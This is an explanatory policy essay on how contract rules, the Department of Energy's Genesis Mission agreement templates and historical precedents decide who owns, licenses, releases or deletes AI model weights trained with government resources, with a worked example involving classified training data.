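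The rules on data and software are more useful to the government. Civilian agencies usually get unlimited rights in data that a contractor first produces under the contract, so they can use it, publish it or pass it to another company. Under defense contracts, the government's rights depend on who paid for the work. It gets unlimited rights if it paid for everything, but if both sides paid, it usually gets "government purpose rights" for five years and unlimited rights afterward. During those five years it can give the material to other contractors for government work, but they can't sell it commercially.

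Officials wrote these rules before anyone traded model weights, but weights are recorded information, so the rules probably cover them. The larger problem is delivery, because if the contract does not require the company to hand over the weights, the government may have a right to use a file that it doesn't possess. Some contracts let an agency order delivery later, typically for up to three years after the work ends.

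### The Genesis Mission templates

President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) told the energy secretary to set clear policies on who owns the program's results and how others may license them. The projects the department selected in July 2026 involve 157 companies. *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (Wagner, 2026) explains that the companies must negotiate "other transaction" agreements. Ordinary procurement rules do not apply to these agreements, so the department can ask for broader rights than usual.

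The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) name model weights explicitly. Each side owns what it develops alone, and the two jointly own what they develop together. For a model that the partners adapt from an existing one, they can choose among three arrangements:

- the side that trained the new weights owns them, but the license terms of the original model still apply;
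- both sides own the new weights;
- the laboratory owns the architecture and training code, the company owns the weights, and each licenses its part to the other for the project and for government purposes.

A separate choice about deployment may matter more than ownership. In one version, the company may deploy the model anywhere in the United States. The department and the laboratory keep a permanent license, but for two years they may not share unpublished material outside the government, except with their own contractors. In the other version, the department and its contractor may deploy the model, and the company may use it but not distribute it, so a company that chose this version could own weights it was not allowed to sell.

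The government's rights are weakest where a project builds on a model the company already had. The license to that earlier model covers only the project, so continued use needs a separate agreement. An adapted model is often a complete, slightly altered copy of the original, so a laboratory could own the new weights and still need the company's permission to run them after the project ends. This could come up often, since the Department of Energy's *Models Team Fact Sheet* describes AI agents that run on American companies' best reasoning models, and *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the partners.

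The rules on foreign access exempt free licenses to the general public. Otherwise, a company may not give unpublished project material to anyone under the control of China, Russia or a few other countries, and for two years it needs the department's approval to give that material to any foreign-controlled firm. These rules would therefore let a company release its model to everyone even if it could not license the model to a British firm, though export law or the templates' safety review might still prevent the release.

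### Five things to do with the weights

When an emergency ends, the government and the operator could choose any of five arrangements for the weights. The judgments in the table are inferences, because no government has had to make this choice.

| Outcome | Who gains power | Main cost | Security needed | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator keeps them | The company | The public pays again for access | Strong protection at one company | Inspectors can check the copies they know about |
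| The state alone keeps them | The officials who control the model | Chips and staff, and lost civilian use | Isolated machines and cleared staff | The state can check its own copies but not whether the company kept one |
| Shared licenses | The company, the state and any other license holders | A lower price from each buyer | Strong protection at every holder | Partly, with a register and audits |
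| Public release | Anyone with enough chips, including foreign states | Misuse that nobody can reverse | Careful testing beforehand, none afterward | Yes, anyone can download the file |
| Deletion | Nobody directly, though owners of rival models benefit | The cost of training again | Control of every copy until someone erases it | No, beyond the known copies |

If the operator keeps the weights, its engineers can maintain the model and its commercial customers would help pay for it. But if the state needs the model later, it has to buy access from the only seller, so it should fix a price for future access while the operator still wants the emergency contract. An inspector can check that nobody has altered the stored files by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with one on record, but this would not reveal an extra copy.

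**The state alone keeps them.** This is the atomic model, and it suits weights that could do serious harm in other hands. But a government with sole control of a very capable model could use it for surveillance or against political opponents, and no competitor would notice. Someone outside the agency, such as a court or a congressional committee, would need to see records of how officials used it. The state would also depend on the operator's engineers unless it hired its own.

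Under a shared license, the company and the state each have a copy of the weights, just as both could use an invention under the long form. The state could also license smaller companies, much as Alcoa's free patent license helped Reynolds. Those companies would still need chips, but they wouldn't have to pay for training. Each extra holder is another place from which someone could steal the weights. If each holder had a 2 percent chance of losing them in a year, there would be almost a 10 percent chance that at least one of five holders did. Shared licenses are therefore probably a good choice for ordinary commercial models but a poor one for the most dangerous models.

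The Energy Department already plans to publicly release models it makes for science. In 2026 it announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model it is developing with Arcee, and asked universities, laboratories and companies to contribute data and tests. Contributors state how the department may handle their material, and reviewers check the rights before accepting it. Public release lets small laboratories use a model without negotiating with its owner. It also lets people retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and gives rival governments the same weights as local universities.

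A government can release information gradually. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Army published the Smyth report, an official account of the bomb project that left out the engineering details. With a model, officials could first publish test results, then let researchers use it through a supervised service, and release the weights only if they found nothing alarming. They can release secret weights at any time but cannot take them back, so waiting has some value when they are unsure. Waiting also reduces the benefit of release, because the model becomes less useful every month.

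**Deletion** makes sense when a model was built for a weapon or a cyberattack and the government no longer wants anyone to have it. South Africa did something similar when it dismantled its six atomic bombs and destroyed the design documents. International inspectors could account for the uranium, but they could not prove that nobody had kept any of the designs.

American regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. The commission relied on a sworn statement that the company had done so. A false sworn statement is a crime, which gives executives a reason to comply but doesn't stop an employee who has already taken a copy from keeping it. Deleting the weights also leaves the data, code and engineers in place, so it may delay a replacement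 model by only a few months.

### A company's code, a public cluster and classified data

Suppose the government pays for a cluster of 20,000 chips in an emergency. A company spends 90 days training a model on it, using classified military data and its own code. When the emergency ends, the government wants to sell the cluster, and both the government and the company want the model.

Owning the chips or the code does not by itself give either side the weights. Under the wartime practice, the public equipment would favor the short form, while the company's own staff and earlier work would favor the long form. Under present defense rules, the government would probably get government purpose rights, because both sides paid for part of the development. The company would keep its code, so the government could hold a copy of the weights that it could not easily run.

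Training on classified data limits what the company can do with the weights, even if it owns them. Models can memorize passages from their training data and repeat them, so officials would probably classify the weights at the level of the most sensitive training data. The company could not then move the model to its commercial servers. It might ask the government to declassify the weights, but nobody has a reliable test to show that a model cannot reveal a particular secret.

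The Genesis templates are a poor guide here because the department doesn't expect those projects to produce classified results. The templates let the department review the work at any time. A company that reports information it thinks needs classifying must restrict access while it waits for a reply, but for no more than 30 days in most cases and 90 days for nuclear information. If the department hasn't replied by then, the contract no longer requires the restriction. Under the 1946 Act, atomic data stayed secret until the commission acted. That rule is safer for weights trained on military secrets, but it needs a deadline for officials to answer.

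The company could avoid much of the dispute by training on unclassified data first, saving a copy of the weights, and adding the classified data only in a final stage. The company would leave with the saved copy, and only the state would keep the final version. Each could also have a license to use the saved copy, as under the long form. The state would need a separate license for the code that runs its version.

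At $2 per chip-hour, running 20,000 chips for 90 days costs about $86 million. If the classified data was confined to one stage that used 2 percent of the computing, the company could redo that stage with other data for about $1.7 million. If classified data had been mixed in from the start, the company would have to repeat the whole run to get a model without it. Researchers have tried to make trained models forget particular data, but others have often recovered the information afterward.

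The government would also need evidence that the company had saved its copy before the classified stage. The Genesis templates require partners to keep training logs detailed enough to reproduce their results. An inspector could use such logs to rerun a short stretch of training and check whether it produced nearly the same weights. The government should remove the cluster's storage drives before the sale, because a buyer could otherwise find the final weights on them.

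The engineers would go back to the company knowing which methods had worked on a very large cluster. Their security clearances would bar them from revealing the secrets in the data, but not from using what they had learned about training models. The company would benefit from that experience even if the government kept or deleted every copy of the weights.
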